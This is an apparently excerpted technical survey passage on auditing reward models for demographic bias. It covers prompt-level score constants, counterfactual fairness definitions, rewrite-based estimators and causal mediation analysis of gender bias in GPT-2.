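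Suppose a developer builds a fine-tuning dataset from responses that score at least 2.0. An answer that scores 2.10 under a prompt from a white user might score 1.86 under the same prompt from a Black user, and the developer would discard it. The dataset would end up with fewer good answers to Black users. A similar problem arises if an organisation puts each applicant's details in a separate prompt and ranks the applicants by score, because an applicant could lose a place even if the difference in score is only an arbitrary constant.

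Subtracting each prompt's average score would remove the constant, but it can make the scores worse for selecting helpful responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with the same Skywork model that Demir and colleagues used. They selected the top 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts, where people had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Selection by raw score gave an average rating of 3.27. When they first subtracted each prompt's average, estimated from separate responses, the average rating was 2.94, not far above the 2.83 expected from random selection. The constants evidently carry useful information about which prompts have better answers, even though the loss does not require it.

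On a second dataset, human ratings showed almost no difference in average helpfulness between prompts, yet about half of the variation in the Skywork scores was between prompts. For a more targeted correction of a known cue, a developer could score each response under both versions of the prompt and average the two scores. This removes the gap between the versions and keeps the rest of the prompt-level information, but it doubles the computation needed for scoring and works only for cues that the developer can swap.

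### What an internal test should measure

The right measurement, or readout, depends on where the cue is and how the scores will be used:

| Place of the cue | Use of the scores | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Comparing responses to one prompt | r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b), where y_a and y_b differ only in the cue |
| Prompt | Comparing responses to one prompt | D, the difference of differences |
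| Prompt | Thresholds or rankings across prompts | r(x, y) − r(x′, y), the raw gap |

When the cue is in the response, both scores share a prompt, so the prompt's constant cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The prefix tests by Kumar and colleagues put the cue in the response, so prompt constants can't explain their results.

When the cue is in the prompt, experimenters need to measure an intervention's effect on more than one response. Altering a representation of gender might move one response's score by 0.24 points, but if it moves every other response's score by the same amount, it has no effect on GRPO. The location of the representation doesn't show whether this is the case. Attention carries information only forward, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are the same whichever response follows, and a gender variable found there could contribute to the constant, the own-prompt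 bonus or both.

D is easy to compute from the activations. With the reward head r = w · h + b, it becomes

D = w · {[h(x, y₁) − h(x, y₂)] − [h(x′, y₁) − h(x′, y₂)]}.

The term b drops out, along with any change in h that is the same for both responses.

The experimenter must also decide in advance which response is y₁. Swapping y₁ and y₂ reverses the sign of D, so an average over pairs in random order will be close to zero even in a heavily biased model. In Demir and colleagues' data, the natural choice for y₁ is the response written for x. Another option is to choose pairs that differ in a suspected trait and order them by it, for example with the reassuring answer as y₁ and the technical one as y₂.

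For a reward model to be used with GRPO, the experimenter should also check standardized scores in groups of more than two responses. In the example with made-up scores, D is 0.5, but a group of only y₁ and y₂ would have almost identical standardized scores under both prompts, because y₁ scores higher under both. The cue changes GRPO's training signal only if it changes the order of the responses or their relative spacing.

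## Counterfactual fairness and how to change only the attribute

So far, changing the cue has meant changing a few words. But if a person's race or sex had been different, other things about them would probably have been different too. They might have gone to another school or grown up speaking another dialect. Counterfactual fairness is the best-known attempt to define what should change along with a protected attribute and what should stay the same.

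### The definition

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. They work out what would have happened using a structural causal model, a set of equations that each compute one observed variable from its causes. Some of those causes are unobserved background factors, written U, that no other variable in the model affects.

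Write A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other observed features and Ŷ for the prediction. Finding the prediction for the same person in another group takes three steps:

1. Infer the background factors U from the person's actual features and group.
2. Replace the equation for A with the new value, a′.
3. Recompute everything that depends on A, keeping U as inferred.

The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every alternative group a′ and every possible value y,

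P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides of the formula describe the same actual person, with features x and group a, and differ only in the group assigned in step 2. The formula uses probabilities because the person's features may not determine U exactly.

The condition applies to individuals, so equal averages across groups aren't enough. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule could treat half the people much worse and the other half much better without changing the average.

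### A full counterfactual and a word swap

Suppose a scholarship fund asks every applicant the same question and scores the essays with a reward model. Let A be 1 for applicants from a group whose schools have less money, and 0 for everyone else. Three features of an essay affect the score: S, the amount of schooling it shows; D, the number of dialect features; and C, which is 1 if the writer mentions belonging to the group and 0 if the writer mentions belonging to another. Assume these equations:

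- S = 6 − 2A + U_S
- D = 4A + U_D
- C = A

One applicant from the group writes an essay with S = 5, D = 5 and C = 1. The equations give U_S = 1 and U_D = 1. Setting A to 0 and recomputing gives S = 7, D = 1 and C = 0, whereas a word swap changes only C.

The table compares two possible reward models, P and Q:

| Version of the essay | S | D | C | P: 0.5S − 0.25D − 0.1C | Q: 0.5(S + 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
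| As written | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.15 | 3.50 |
| Group word swapped | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Full counterfactual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.50 |

Under P, the word swap raises the score by 0.10 and the full counterfactual raises it by 2.10. A swap test would report a small bias, although most of the applicant's disadvantage comes through schooling and dialect. (Someone might think schooling is a fair reason for a lower score. Path-specific versions of the definition allow for that by exempting some routes.)

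Q, by contrast, fails the swap test by a full point but satisfies counterfactual fairness, because S + 2C always equals 6 + U_S, which doesn't depend on the group. Q uses the group word to correct for the difference in schooling, so a reward model can be counterfactually fair because it uses a protected attribute.

Kusner and colleagues give a similar example about car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they don't drive more aggressively. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge that group. Using a linear model that also includes race avoids this.

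They also tried the method on records of 21,790 US law students. They assumed that race, sex and an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge, all affected grades and test scores, and then predicted first-year grades from the inferred knowledge alone. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every feature. An ordinary model that left out race and sex was still unfair, because its predictions shifted when they changed a student's race in the assumed causal model.

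### The equations are assumptions

These answers depend on the equations, and data can't fully determine what the equations are. Suppose the true equation for schooling in the essay example is

S = 6 − 2A + (1 − 2A)U_S

and U_S is equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount. Each group then has the same distribution of schooling as before. Even an experiment that could assign people to groups at random wouldn't distinguish the two equations.

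However, they give different results for the applicant. With A = 1 and S = 5, the new equation gives U_S = −1, so the applicant's schooling would still have been 5 in the other group. The full counterfactual score under P falls from 3.25 to 2.25, and the measured unfairness falls from 2.10 to 1.10. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same observations and experiments, so part of any such model remains a conjecture.

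A reward model's training data makes this harder, because it contains prompts, responses and preferences but usually no record of the writers' schooling or its causes. An auditor who wants the full counterfactual therefore has to rely on a theory of society from another source.

### From people to words

Researchers who work with text usually avoid this problem by changing the definition. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They call a classifier f counterfactually fair if

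|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is a set of altered copies of x and ε is a small tolerance. In their main version, the copies come from swapping one identity word for another. This needs no equations for society and no inference about background factors. It also covers much less, as Garg and colleagues say themselves. Turning "Christians go to church" into a sentence about Jews, for example, means changing "church" as well.

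Some swaps should change the output. For example, "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues therefore focused on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such cases. Demir and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they selected prompts for their reward model test.

The most effective training method penalized differences between the classifier's outputs for a text and its altered copy. For the 35 identity words used in training, the average gap on non-toxic comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002. For words held out of training, it fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. A classifier can therefore pass for every word on the test list and still keep most of its bias for other words.

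Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a more general definition. Let Z be anything that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except in cases with zero probability.

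When Z is a protected attribute, this condition is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. It covers every change in the text that Z would cause, not just a swapped word. But ordinary data never includes both X(z) and X(z′) for the same text, so we can't use it to check the condition directly.

Veitch and colleagues instead derived patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on how the data arose. If the label comes first and shapes the text, as when a reviewer picks a star rating and then explains it, the predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same label. If the text comes first, and Z is linked to the label only through a common cause, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.

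Preference data seems closer to the second case, because labellers read the responses before they choose. But a different pattern can apply if the link between Z and the label comes from how developers selected the examples. A developer who downloads a preference dataset often won't know which pattern applies.

Veitch and colleagues trained text classifiers on Amazon reviews with a penalty for departing from one pattern or the other, then tested them by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The matching penalty made the classifiers less sensitive to the swap, but the wrong penalty made them more sensitive on data where the label shaped the text. The right pattern is necessary but not sufficient for invariance to Z, because two groups can have the same distribution of scores even if changing Z changes individual scores.

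### Fairness constraints in reward training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, brought the term into reward model training, with another change of meaning. Their method, FARO, starts from p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the human choice under the Bradley–Terry formula. It then limits how much the average of p can differ between demographic groups. There are three versions:

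- Demographic parity compares the averages across all pairs.
- Equalized odds compares them separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks incorrectly.
- Counterfactual fairness compares them among pairs that share a permitted attribute, such as age or education.

Choi and colleagues write U for the permitted attribute, which is a recorded fact about the data rather than an inferred background factor. Their third condition requires that reward models agree with human choices about equally strongly for, say, women and men of the same age. This is close to the gap in agreement that Li and colleagues measured, and it involves no causal model or altered text. The condition compares only averages, so a reward model can meet it while treating individuals very differently.

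During training, FARO adds the constraint violations to the usual loss, each multiplied by a weight that grows while the violation persists. Choi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining violation is at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(log(1/δ) / n_min)).

Here ρ is the error left by each round of training, T is the number of rounds, R is the largest weight allowed and n_min is the size of the smallest group. O omits constants, and Õ also omits logarithmic factors. More computation shrinks the first two terms, but only more data shrinks the last. With 100 examples in the smallest group and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.17. That is as large as the biggest agreement gap Li and colleagues found, so the guarantee is weak for small groups. The proof also relies on convexity, which neural network training losses generally lack.

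A second theorem guarantees that a policy trained with the constrained reward model will be no less fair than one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error term, but it does not guarantee that the policy will be fairer.

In the experiments, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and used the scores to choose answers on BBQ. The table gives the bias score on ambiguous questions, where lower is better:

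| Starting model | Original language model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy changed by less than five points. However, the comparison is with the original language model, not with a reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint, so some of the improvement could come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraint.

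### Names and dialects carry several signals

A first name can suggest a person's race, but also their social class, age and region. If a reward model responds to each of these separately, the change in score when one name replaces another is

gap = effect of race + effect of class + effect of age + effect of region.

Separating these effects requires names in which the signals vary independently, as with group and familiarity in the short-story example. For each racial group, the test could include names that readers associate with wealthy families and names they associate with poor ones. But the reward model may have learned different associations from text.

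With dialect, it is unclear what should stay fixed. Someone who rewrites a casual tweet in mainstream English will probably also make it more formal and tidy up the spelling. Formality is hard to hold constant as a separate feature because which words sound formal depends partly on dialect. The experimenter therefore has to decide which differences belong to the dialect before measuring its effect.

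Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each paired with a mainstream version that an annotator wrote to express the same intent. They caution that the pairing isolates dialect variation for the test but doesn't separate the dialect from its racial and historical context.

They fine-tuned language models, not reward models, to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings for traits such as intelligence and politeness. For some traits, this reduced the gap when the model rated each tweet alone, but it did not reliably do so when the model rated the two tweets side by side. A reward model that has learned to score matched texts equally might similarly remain biased in a format that its training did not cover.

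### Rewriting twice

A language model can make changes that a word list can't, such as rewriting a whole response in a different tone, but it also tends to make changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for canceling some of these unrequested changes.

Suppose W is 1 if a response has some attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest estimate of the attribute's effect is the average score of responses with it minus the average score of those without it. This estimate is wrong whenever the two sets of responses also differ in other ways, which is also a problem for the audits that compare text from different groups. A better approach is to have a language model rewrite each response with the opposite value of W and compare the scores before and after. But if the rewriter also fixes typos, the difference in scores includes the effect of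 fixing them.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) adds a second rewrite. For a response that starts with W = 1, the procedure is:

1. Rewrite the response so that W = 0.
2. Rewrite the result so that W = 1 again.
3. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second.

For a response that starts with W = 0, the rewrites go in the opposite direction, but the difference is still the W = 1 version's score minus the W = 0 version's score. The original response's score is not used in the comparison. Averaging these differences over all responses gives the estimate.

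In one example from the RATE paper, W is 1 if a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. A review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again and had no typos, also scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it correctly gives an effect of zero.

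The method rests on two assumptions. First, the unrequested changes must follow the same distribution in both directions. Second, their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else:

R = R₁(X, W, Z) + R₂(X, ξ),

where X is the prompt, Z stands for features that rewriting leaves alone and ξ for features that it may change. The difference between the two rewrites is then

[R₁(X, 1, Z) − R₁(X, 0, Z)] + [R₂(X, ξ₁) − R₂(X, ξ₀)],

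where ξ₁ and ξ₀ are the changeable features of the W = 1 and W = 0 rewrites. The first bracket is the effect of the attribute. The second averages to zero, because ξ₁ and ξ₀ come from the same distribution.

Reber and colleagues tested this by adding typos only to the film reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the simple average and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and made the longer reviews in the sample increasingly positive. RATE's estimate of the effect of length also stayed near zero. On real reward models, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the simple average's, which suggests that some reported length bias comes from how it was measured.

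RATE's main experiments covered length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment, but no protected attribute. The first assumption would be harder to meet for dialect. For example, a rewriter might produce fluent mainstream English but awkward African American Language. If the dialect itself lowers a score by 0.1 and the awkwardness lowers it by another 0.4, RATE would estimate the effect of dialect as −0.5, because it always compares an awkward dialect version with a fluent mainstream one. A single rewrite would give −0.1 for responses people wrote in the dialect and −0.5 for the others, or −0.3 on average if there were equal numbers of each. The second rewrite would therefore move the estimate further from the true effect.

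Changing gender could cause a similar problem if the rewriter adds stereotyped details, such as mentions of children, only when it makes the speaker a woman. The second assumption would fail if the rewriter changed how blunt the text was and the reward model penalized blunt phrasing more in a woman's voice than in a man's. Readers can catch some of these problems by comparing the two sets of rewrites, but they may overlook differences that affect the score.

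### Whether race or sex can be switched at all

Better rewriting would not answer a more basic objection, which is that race and sex are not the kind of thing that can change while everything else stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A causal model of discrimination treats sex as one variable and things such as career goals or choice of university department as its effects.
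2. Such models assume modularity, meaning that one can alter one causal link and leave the others as they were.
3. Many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society.
4. Altering them therefore changes the category itself, so the model can't isolate the effect of sex on its own.

They explain the third premise using religion as an example. Believing in the resurrection and attending Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, so they are not effects of being Catholic. If all Catholics started attending Saturday services at a synagogue instead, it would be odd to assume that the category "Catholic" still meant the same thing and had the same effects.

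They also argue that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social meaning of sex. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational, and perhaps unkind. But this would not be discrimination in the same sense unless society also treated people with attached earlobes differently in many other ways.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by considering what race could be. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, it is doubtful that one can change it for a single person and keep the rest of their life the same. The switch makes sense only if race is a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They add that "the same person, but of another race" is vague, because people can disagree about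 which other facts should stay fixed. The scholarship example has this problem because the word swap keeps the applicant's schooling fixed, while the full counterfactual does not.

One reply is that an experimenter doesn't need to change anyone's race. Kusner and colleagues note that employers can randomize the names on job applications, which changes how readers perceive an applicant's race. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for several more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all together is not. Garg and colleagues likewise say they change identity words in a text, not people's identities.

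Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perceived race. They argue that people disagree about what race is, so an experimenter needs a theory of race before saying what a reader has perceived. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also extend their own criticism to most interpretations of audit studies, in which researchers send out matched applications that differ in a signal of race or sex.

For reward models, the reply seems right about the measurement. An experimenter can change the input text, and the difference between the two scores is well defined whatever race turns out to be. The objection still applies to the description of the result. If replacing the names lowers the score by 0.3 points, the experimenter can report that without a theory of race. But to attribute the drop to perceived race, they have to decide whether an impression of poverty that comes with a name is part of perceived race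 or a separate signal to remove.

Another reply is to use backtracking counterfactuals, as *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) does. These keep every equation in the causal model and attribute the change of group to different background conditions, which avoids the assumption of modularity. They still require a causal model and a judgement about which backgrounds count as similar.

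### What the criterion leaves open about the route

Counterfactual fairness is defined in terms of the final prediction and places no condition on the activations that produced it. Like any test based only on scores, it can't distinguish networks that compute the same scores in different ways.

The verdict also doesn't show whether a network uses the attribute. Reward model Q in the scholarship example passes because it uses the group word. If P ignored the group word and scored essays by 0.5S − 0.25D, it would pass any swap of that word but fail the full criterion by 2.00 points. It could do this without any internal variable for the group, because it would need only schooling and dialect to compute the score.

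Garg and colleagues trained two toxicity classifiers that had similar gaps but worked differently inside. One replaced every identity word on a list with the same placeholder, so its gap for those words was exactly zero. The other was trained with the penalty and had a gap of 0.002. To find out what the penalized classifier had learned, they had to look at its word vectors. The average cosine similarity between identity words, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, was 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the baseline. Training had made the words nearly interchangeable inside the network. The penalized classifier gave an identity word alone a 12% chance of being toxic on average, while the other classifier gave the placeholder a 54% chance.

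## Direct and indirect effects inside a network

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. When the mediator is a component of a network, the analysis measures how much of a score gap passes through that component and how much goes around it. Similar word vectors, like those in Garg and colleagues' penalized classifier, don't show this division.

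### Four effects of the same change

Robins and Greenland worked out the basic ideas of direct and indirect effects for epidemiology in 1992. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, gave the definitions that research on neural networks now uses. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin itself affects the disease, so the drug affects recovery both directly and through the aspirin.

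In a reward model, the cue takes the place of the drug and an activation takes the place of the aspirin. Let a be 0 or 1, depending on which group the cue signals. Let g(a) be the value that the activation takes by itself under cue a, and let r(a, m) be the score when the cue is a and an experimenter sets the activation to m. A change from a = 0 to a = 1 then has four effects:

| Effect | Formula | What changes |
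|---|---|---|
| Total effect | r(1, g(1)) − r(0, g(0)) | The cue changes and the activation follows |
| Natural direct effect | r(1, g(0)) − r(0, g(0)) | The cue changes but the activation keeps its original value |
| Natural indirect effect | r(0, g(1)) − r(0, g(0)) | The cue stays the same but the activation takes the value it would have under the other cue |
| Controlled direct effect at m | r(1, m) − r(0, m) | The cue changes while the activation stays at one chosen value m |

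The natural direct effect is close to a legal test for discrimination. Pearl quotes a 1996 US court ruling in which the question is whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". In hiring, the natural indirect effect of sex is the difference that would remain if employers couldn't find out an applicant's sex. That difference would come through things that sex affects, such as qualifications.

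The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Holding aspirin at zero, its level without the drug, gives a natural direct effect of zero, while holding it at one tablet a day gives a controlled direct effect above zero. There is no controlled indirect effect, because isolating it would require blocking the direct path, and fixing a variable only blocks paths through that variable.

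### A penalty that needs both the cue and the variable

Take the reward model for short stories again, with a as the cue from a character's first name and g as the network's variable for the character's ethnic group. Suppose the score is

r = 2 − 0.3a − 0.2g − 0.4ag, with g = a.

The term −0.3a stands for anything the name does without g, perhaps because it is rare. The term −0.2g is a penalty on the group. The term −0.4ag applies only when both are present, as it would if a later layer reacted to the group more strongly when the name was also unusual. There are four possible scores:

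| | g = 0 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| a = 1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Since g = a in ordinary stories, their scores can only be 2.0 or 1.1. The other two scores come from mixed cases, which occur only if someone sets g by hand to differ from a.

The total effect is 1.1 − 2.0 = −0.9. The natural direct effect is 1.7 − 2.0 = −0.3, and the natural indirect effect is 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2. These add up to −0.5. The remaining −0.4 is the interaction, which appears only when the cue and g change together.

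These calculations start from a = 0. An experimenter could equally start from a story with a = 1 and ask how much of its penalty depends on g. Switching g off raises the score from 1.1 to 1.7, so g accounts for −0.6 of the total. This indirect effect is three times as large as the one measured from a = 0 in the same network, because it includes the interaction.

The share of the penalty that goes through g therefore depends on the starting point. It is 0.2/0.9, or 22%, from a = 0 and 0.6/0.9, or 67%, from a = 1. More data would not resolve the difference, because all four scores are already known exactly. Pearl showed that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change, from a = 1 to a = 0, has an indirect effect of +0.6, so the total effect is −0.3 − 0.6 = −0.9. Direct and indirect effects measured from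 the same starting point add up to the total if the model is linear, but not in general.

Epidemiologists have a convention for calculating the percentage mediated. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* counts both the indirect effect and the interaction that involves the mediator, which gives 67% here. The convention makes studies comparable, but it attributes to g a penalty that also requires the name.

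A developer who wants to repair the model can use the controlled direct effect, which in this example is −0.3 − 0.4m when g is held at m. Holding g at 0 for every story leaves a gap of 0.3 points, and holding it at 1 leaves a gap of 0.7, so choosing the wrong value can leave most of the bias in place.

The names of these effects also vary between papers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the −0.6 the "natural indirect effect" and the −0.2 the "pure indirect effect". *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) makes a different distinction, using "direct effect" for the part of a component's contribution to the output that does not pass through later layers. Reporting all four scores avoids the confusion.

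### Why studies of people need assumptions

In medicine, researchers cannot observe the mixed case. Suppose they randomly assign both the drug and the aspirin. Among patients on the drug, half of those given aspirin recover, as do half of those not given it. In a separate group that gets no drug and chooses freely whether to take aspirin, half take it. The natural direct effect also requires the share of patients who would recover if they took the drug along with whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

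That share could be anything from 0% to 100%. The drug might work for half the patients only with aspirin and for the other half only without it. Then everyone recovers if the patients who choose aspirin are the ones who need it, and nobody recovers if the other half choose it. Both possibilities fit the trial data. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives general bounds for yes/no variables, which produce the same range.

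Researchers usually narrow the range by assuming that the two things are unrelated, which would make the answer 50%. Write Y(a, m) for a patient's outcome under treatment a and mediator value m, and M(a′) for the mediator value the patient would have under the other treatment. The assumption that Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a′) is called cross-world independence, because the outcome belongs to a world where the patient gets the drug and the mediator value belongs to a world where the same patient doesn't.

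The cross-world assumption relates what would happen to a patient under two different conditions, and no patient can be under both at once. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that no physical experiment can ensure the assumption, and *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) calls it the most controversial assumption that mediation analysis needs. Robins and Greenland noted that checking it would require a trial in which each person goes through both conditions with no carryover between them.

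Andrews and Didelez give an example of how the assumption could fail undetected. Knee replacement improves quality of life, partly by making people walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows people down if they keep their natural knee and worsens scarring if they have surgery. Under either treatment, the gene doesn't affect both walking speed and quality of life, except when it affects quality of life through walking speed, so the usual checks for confounding would miss it. But it links the walking speed people would have had without surgery to their quality of life after surgery.

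Researchers who only observe the mediator must also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. For instance, sicker patients might take more aspirin and also recover less often. Having several mediators makes the problem harder. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) explains that if the treatment changes one mediator, which then affects both a later mediator and the outcome, the data do not identify the natural effects through the later mediator, even if researchers measure the earlier one.

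A reward model avoids these problems because an experimenter can score the same text under both cues. The experimenter first runs the model with a = 0 and records the activation g(0), then runs it with a = 1 while setting the activation to g(0), which gives the score r(1, g(0)). Nothing carries over between runs, and no hidden factor can influence the activation's value because the experimenter sets it. All four effects are therefore identified for a given text and activation without a cross-world assumption.

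### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied GPT-2, which generates text and has no reward head. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), this work popularized intervening on activations to explain what networks do.

One of their tests used prompts such as "The nurse said that". They divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". In their worked example, "he" had a 3.1% chance and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined each effect as a proportional change, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

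This number measures more than stereotyping, because "he" ought to be more likely than "she" after "The man said that". A model that gave both pronouns equal chances after "nurse" would still have a total effect of about 12.

Vig and colleagues' other test used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (about the nurse) or "was screaming" (about the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and measured how the relative probability of the two continuations changed. Here the mediators were attention heads, the units within a layer that each determine which earlier words to draw information from.

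A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, and setting ten of them to the values they take under the other pronoun changed the output as much as setting all 144. In the profession test, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. Most of these neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer after them. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights had almost no total effect in either test, so the effects come from training.

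*What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) applied the method to the language models GPT-2 and BERT after training meant to reduce gender bias and after fine-tuning to detect toxic comments. The neurons that changed most were in the first two layers. It is an open question whether the same layers matter in a reward model, because preference training could create new routes to the score in later layers.

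### Which activations make up the mediator

The formulas work for any mediator, so they don't help anyone choose one, but the choice matters. In the GPT-2 profession test, setting every neuron at the position of the profession word gave an indirect effect of 112.3, exactly the total effect. This result was guaranteed, because replacing everything the network computes at that word is equivalent to replacing the word. An indirect effect equal to the total effect is therefore no evidence of a gender representation if the mediator is large enough to hold everything about the word.

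Mueller and colleagues compare neurons with directions in activation space as units to change in an experiment. A neuron is easy to find and change, and an experimenter can test every neuron in turn, but testing every combination of n neurons would take 2ⁿ experiments. Many concepts also don't line up with individual neurons. A direction may fit a concept better, but finding one requires an extra tool, such as a probe, which could introduce its own errors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a "feature": a neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary of directions, and a part of a circuit. Two research teams could therefore both report the effect of "the gender feature" but be referring to different activations.

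With the short stories, a mediator that included both g and f, the variable for unfamiliar names, would account for the whole gap in both Model A and Model B. We could distinguish the two models only by using a mediator that excludes f.

### How several mediators combine

Researchers often measure the effect of one component at a time and rank the components, which can mislead if their effects overlap. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.5 points when either of two internal variables signals a group, but deducts nothing extra when both do. If both are off for a story, switching on either one lowers the score by 0.5, so their separate effects add up to twice their true combined effect. If both are on, switching off either one changes nothing, so an experimenter who ran only that test would conclude that neither variable matters.

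The effects of changing components separately can also add up to much less than the effect of changing them together. When Vig and colleagues changed one GPT-2 neuron at a time, the effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they changed all the neurons together. But for attention heads, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of GPT-2 they tested.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied these interactions in a task where GPT-2 must choose which of two names completes a sentence. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads as mainly responsible for choosing the right name. Disabling those 26 cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by 4.75 points, but disabling all 144 cut it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped when the 26 were working but pushed towards the wrong name when the 26 were disabled.

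The effect of an individual head also depended on which run was the starting point. Putting one head's normal output into a run on an altered prompt raised the lead by 2.58 points, but removing that output from an ordinary run lowered the lead by only 0.29.

They also derived a formula for the interaction between a component and the rest of the network:

interaction = δ_M · H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the component's output when the input changes, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ measures how sharply the later layers curve in between. If the later layers respond linearly, H̄ is zero and so is the interaction. If the two inputs are nearly alike, both changes are small and the interaction usually is too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use this to explain why direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total when Vig and colleagues changed "she"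 to "he".

Counterfactual pairs for reward models often differ by only one word, which should help but is not a guarantee. On a gender task from Vig and colleagues, two rankings of GPT-2's heads, one from each starting point, had a correlation of only 0.60.

Reward models have the advantage of a linear reward head. If the mediator is a direction in h, the reward head's input vector, its contribution adds to the rest of the score without interaction. But a direction in h may already combine gender with much else. A gender variable in an earlier layer passes through the nonlinear layers above it, where interactions can arise.

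### What an average can hide

A reward model's gender variable could favour women in stories about nurses and men in stories about engineers. If these effects cancelled out, the variable's average indirect effect would be zero even though it changed every score.

In the GPT-2 study, Vig and colleagues filtered the pronoun sentences for their main results. They removed the sentences with a negative total effect, where changing the pronoun shifted the output in the unexpected direction, and then the lowest quarter of those with a positive effect. For the smallest model they tested, this left 61 of 160 sentences, which implies that about half of the original sentences had a negative effect. The average total effect was 0.118 in the filtered set and 0.012 in the full set. Filtering makes sense for studying how an expected bias works, but the filtered results are weak evidence of how common the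 bias is.

The average effect can also depend heavily on the mix of inputs. In the profession test, the total effect in the smallest standard GPT-2 was 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male. An auditor should report not only the average but also the spread of individual effects, preferably separated by type of text.

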